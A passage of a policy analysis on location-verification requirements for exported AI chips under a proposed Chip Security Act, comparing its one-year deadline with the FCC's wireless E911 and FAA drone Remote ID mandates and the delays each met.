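CAIS Action Fund calls the associations' demand for proof a Catch-22, arguing that they oppose deployment and then cite the lack of it as a reason for doubt. The argument has some force, particularly because the associations never said what a trial would have to show. But a company can deploy a location check without a law requiring it. Nvidia has done so, and the other members of the Semiconductor Industry Association could have run their own trials at any time since July 2025.

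Most of the missing proof could be gathered without testing tens of millions of chips worldwide. To test security, hired specialists could attack a few dozen machines. Engineers could measure accuracy near the border with some chips in Hanoi and Seoul. A varied sample of sites would show how often honest customers fail the check. If it wrongly failed one site in a hundred, a trial at 300 randomly chosen sites would have a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one failure. The number of sites matters more than the number of chips because all the chips in one data centre share its internet connection.

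Small trials can't show how smugglers would behave if they had to pass a location check to get chips, because volunteers have no reason to cheat and hired attackers have no shipment to sell. To find out, someone has to make the check a condition of getting chips. A government can do this by law, or a chipmaker can do it by contract, as Nvidia has now said it will.

The June 2026 text offers a compromise between the two positions. Congress would pass the law first, and Commerce would then have 210 days to assess the mechanisms and report before it proposed a rule. NIST is part of Commerce, so Commerce could give it much of the review that the associations asked for. The 210 days would be enough for the trials described here, but not for a full international standard. If pings performed poorly, Commerce could use audits instead, so exporters would not face a duty they couldn't meet.

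There is therefore little reason to demand proof before Congress acts, but strong reason to demand it before Commerce requires pings from everyone. Nvidia's new contract condition could supply much of that proof. Nvidia presents Fleet Intelligence as a way for customers to verify their chips for BIS audits, so Commerce could ask how many enrolled chips fail a check, how many disappear, and what investigators find when they inspect.

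## What happened when regulators set dates for location features in phones and drones?

Two US regulators have already set deadlines for products to start reporting their location. In 1996 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) told mobile phone companies to locate people who call 911, the emergency number. In 2021 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) told drone makers and owners to adopt Remote ID, a radio signal that identifies a drone and gives its position. Both regulators allowed much more time than the one year in the Chip Security Act, but both still had to relax some of their deadlines. Some of the technology failed, but late supplies, late decisions and old equipment caused at least as much of the delay.

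### Five years to find a caller

The FCC's *Compatibility of Wireless Services With Enhanced 911* (1996) required phone companies to locate emergency callers in two phases. By April 1998, they had to pass on a caller's number and the location of the cell tower that picked up the call. By October 1, 2001, five years after the rule took effect, they had to give the caller's latitude and longitude, to within 125 metres in 67 per cent of cases. Both requirements applied only where the local emergency call centre had asked for the information and could use it. The five-year deadline came from an agreement between the phone industry's trade association and public-safety groups.

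Companies could locate a phone in two ways. In the network method, equipment at the cell towers works out a phone's position from its signal, so it works with old phones. In the handset method, the phone finds its own position, usually with GPS, which requires the right parts or software. The 1996 rule in effect excluded the handset method, because every caller in an area had to be locatable from the same day. The FCC's *Wireless Radio Services; Compatibility With Enhanced 911 Emergency Calling Systems* (1999) let companies phase in new phones instead. In return, they had to locate 67 per cent of calls to within 50 metres, compared with 100 metres for the network method.

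The FCC's *Fourth Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2000) required companies that chose handset-based location to start selling phones with the feature by October 2001, seven months later than the FCC had first required. All their new digital phones needed it by the end of 2002, and 95 per cent of all their customers' phones needed it by the end of 2005, though no customer had to give up an old phone.

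Nokia, Motorola and Ericsson had asked for far more time. They did not plan to develop GPS phones until phone companies placed firm orders, and they might then need another 18 months to begin deliveries. The FCC thought this unfortunate but could not make the manufacturers hurry, because its rules applied only to phone companies.

The FCC refused a long delay partly because field trials had gone well. In a 1998 trial near Seattle, a GPS system located 74 per cent of calls to within about 46 metres. The FCC concluded from such results that suitable technology was available or soon would be.

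### October 2001

A year later the phone companies were not ready, mainly because the software for their switches, the computers that route calls, was not finished. The equipment maker Lucent told the FCC in August 2001 that no manufacturer would have a complete product on sale in time, according to the FCC's *Request for Waiver by Sprint Spectrum L.P. d/b/a Sprint PCS* (2001). Sprint had ordered its software early, but Lucent's interim patch failed in testing, and a second supplier, Nortel, was also late. The FCC gave Sprint until August 2002 to finish upgrading its switches.

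Sprint also wanted to introduce GPS phones along with its new third-generation phones. Public-safety groups complained that it was putting its commercial plans first. Companies naturally try to add a required feature when they are already changing a product, and the FCC largely let Sprint do this. It allowed a slower start but held Sprint to the end-of-2002 date for all new phones.

Verizon, by contrast, was late because it changed methods. It had planned to use the network method, but got disappointing results in trials and chose handsets instead in July 2001, about two months before the deadline. In *Request for Waiver by Verizon Wireless* (2001), the FCC accepted a date of March 2003 for the last switches and the end of 2003 for all new phones. It also said that Verizon might have managed a faster schedule if it had chosen handsets sooner.

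Another method failed after the FCC made a special exception for it. In 2000 the agency let VoiceStream, later T-Mobile, use a system that needed new software in both the phones and the network, because it might be the only one available soon for the company's type of network. *E911*, in Urgent Communications, reported that T-Mobile, AT&T Wireless and Cingular eventually replaced that system with a network method that cost more and was less accurate.

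The call centres were slower still, and dispatchers couldn't use a phone's location until their centre could receive it. There were more than 6,000 centres, according to *Uneven Implementation of Wireless Enhanced 911 Raises Prospect of Piecemeal Availability* (2003), a report by the GAO, Congress's audit office. In October 2003, two years after the start date, only 18 per cent had the precise service, and many places had no plan to pay for it (Route Fifty's *GAO* (2003)).

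### The last few phones

The FCC had kept one deadline fixed through all these concessions. By the end of 2005, 95 per cent of phones in use had to have location features. No company using the handset method met the deadline. Verizon was the first to reach 95 per cent, in May 2006, according to RCR Wireless News' *Verizon Wireless first to hit 95% for E-911 mandate* (2006). By then it had stopped activating phones without GPS. U.S. Cellular needed about eight extra months and Alltel 17.

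By then the phones were easy to buy. According to the FCC's *Joint Petition of CTIA and the Rural Cellular Association* (2007), the industry's main explanation was that most communities still lacked the precise service, so customers saw little reason to replace their phones. Even where call centres were ready, some people preferred to keep their old phones, especially rural customers whose analogue models had a longer range. The FCC refused to suspend the deadline. It had warned in 1999 that companies would have to do more than wait for people to replace their phones, and had suggested rebates and exchanges.

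Sprint Nextel, formed by a merger in 2005, did worst, with 81.3 per cent at the deadline. Part of its trouble came from a hidden software fault that disabled location in about 4.7 million Nextel phones at once on July 18, 2004. The phones needed only a software update. According to the FCC's *Request for Waiver of Location-Capable Handset Penetration Deadline by Sprint Nextel Corporation* (2007), Nextel sent 2.14 million customers a free kit to install it, wrote to every affected customer at least twice, and offered to install it in its shops. Fifteen months later, most of them still hadn't had their phones repaired or replaced, which bears directly on any plan that relies on updates. Nextel also offered certain large customers 37,000 free replacement phones, but they requested only 3,095.

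The FCC accepted that the fault was beyond Sprint Nextel's control but refused to give it more time, because the company would have reached only 88 per cent without the fault and had no convincing plan for the rest. In August 2007 the FCC proposed fines totalling $2.8 million for Sprint Nextel, Alltel and U.S. Cellular, a very small sum for companies of their size (Los Angeles Times' *Fines proposed for 3 wireless carriers* (2007)).

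### Remote ID for drones

The FAA published its Remote ID rule on January 15, 2021. Makers had until September 2022 to build the feature into new drones, and operators had until September 16, 2023 to stop flying without it. The operators' deadline applied to drones people already owned. Owners could install a firmware update if the maker offered one, attach a small broadcast module, or fly only in areas the FAA had approved for drones without Remote ID.

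Makers had to follow a technical standard that the FAA had accepted, and their date slipped because the agency was late in accepting one. The FAA therefore promised leniency for about three months, until December 2022.

A year later, operators had trouble too. Modules were scarce, expensive and slow to arrive, according to the FAA's *Enforcement Policy Regarding Operator Compliance Deadline for Remote Identification of Unmanned Aircraft* (2023). Operators, including many public-safety agencies, also struggled to get firmware updates for some existing models. In late August 2023, about 261,000 certified pilots and 328,000 recreational flyers still had no Remote ID. The FAA had approved 412 special flying areas and had yet to review 1,206 applications for more.

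Days before the deadline, the FAA said it would consider these problems before punishing anyone for flying without Remote ID through March 16, 2024. The FAA's *Remote ID Announcement Talking Points* (2023) make clear that the legal date did not change. The FAA (2024) ended its leniency on schedule after concluding that operators could now get enough modules, according to a law firm's note on JD Supra. Most owners may still not have fitted one.

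### How long the slips were

The table puts the main dates side by side. For the first two rows, the slip is the extra time the FCC allowed.

| Duty | Time allowed | Slip | Main cause | Existing devices covered? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phone networks give precise locations | 5 years | 10 months for Sprint's last switches, 17 for Verizon's | Late switch software | Yes, with the network method |
| All new digital phones have location | About 3 years from the 1999 rule | None for Sprint, 1 year for Verizon, nearly 2 for Nextel | Verizon's late change of method; Nextel's dependence on one supplier | No |
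| 95% of phones in use have location | About 6 years from the 1999 rule | 5 to 17 months at three companies, longer than 5 at Sprint Nextel | Owners kept old phones | Yes, through a target for each company |
| New drones have Remote ID | 20 months | 3 months | FAA accepted a standard late | No |
| Operators use Remote ID | 32 months | 6 months | Too few modules, firmware trouble, FAA backlog | Yes, if flown outside approved areas |

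For the one-year deadline in the bill, the length of these delays in months is probably a better guide than their length as a share of the time allowed. A supplier that misses a software release delays its customers by the same number of months whether they had one year or five. Even the shortest of these delays would use up a quarter of the year in the bill. Several look modest as a share of the time allowed. The two drone delays and the switch delays at Sprint and Verizon ran to between 15 and 28 per cent, which would be two to three and a half months on a one-year deadline.

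But much of the five years for phones was spent inventing and testing methods. A chipmaker that uses pings would start with hardware that can already sign a reply, and could have basic firmware ready in perhaps six to nine months.

### Would AI chips do better?

A deadline for AI chips should in some ways be easier to meet than the deadlines for phones and drones. The bill applies when somebody exports or transfers a chip, so it is closer to the rule for new phones than to the target for phones in use, which depended on millions of customers. The owners who do need updates are mostly companies with technical staff, who can update thousands of chips in a data centre with one decision. A location check also costs very little compared with an AI chip, whereas a hobbyist may resent paying for a module on a cheap drone.

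Having few chip makers has both advantages and risks. Nvidia could settle most technical questions for its own chips without waiting for an industry committee. But Nextel bought phones only from Motorola, and had no alternative when Motorola was late and again when its software failed. A bad firmware release from Nvidia could similarly disable location checks on a large share of the world's AI chips in a day. Like Sprint, server builders that export Nvidia's chips could also be legally responsible for a feature that only their supplier can deliver.

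The penalty for being late would be much heavier for chip exporters than it was for phone companies. Phone companies that missed the 2005 date kept selling phones and faced small fines 20 months later. An exporter without an accepted mechanism would be legally barred from shipping its chips. This gives chipmakers a strong reason to be ready, but it also makes the deadline harder for the government to enforce. The FAA relented partly because strict enforcement could have grounded many drones. The Commerce Department would face similar pressure with billions of dollars of exports at stake, though it could temporarily accept audits instead of waiving the requirement.

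The FCC's handling of Verizon suggests that a regulator can extend an early deadline without badly delaying the final one. The FCC gave Verizon an extra year to put location in all new phones, and Verizon still reached the 95 per cent target only five months late. The FCC had attached conditions, including quarterly progress reports from both Verizon and Sprint, and Sprint's reports had to include a sworn statement from a company officer. Commerce could set similar conditions for a chipmaker that needed more time.

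Neither precedent is much of a guide to owners who want to cheat. People who call 911 nearly always want to be found, and the operators who wrote to the FAA were asking how to comply. A 95 per cent target makes sense for a rescue service, because each additional phone it can locate helps somebody, but it would be a poor measure for export controls. If a million chips were abroad and 95 per cent of them responded to pings, the 50,000 that didn't might include every smuggled chip.

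Two cases, both American and about consumer products, are too few to estimate the odds that a chip deadline would slip, but they show where problems could arise. The 1998 field trials succeeded, yet the switch software was late in 2001, which is a reason for caution about treating a working prototype as proof that a whole system is feasible. The FAA's late standard is an even closer parallel, because the bill would let Commerce publish its final rule on the day companies must comply. Like the call centres, BIS needs a working system of its own by the same date.

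The phone and drone precedents offer the least evidence about new circuits. The closest example is the 18 months that phone makers wanted between a firm order and the first GPS phones, but by then other companies were already selling GPS chips or were about to. For AI chips, no chipmaker is known to have a finished location circuit ready to order.
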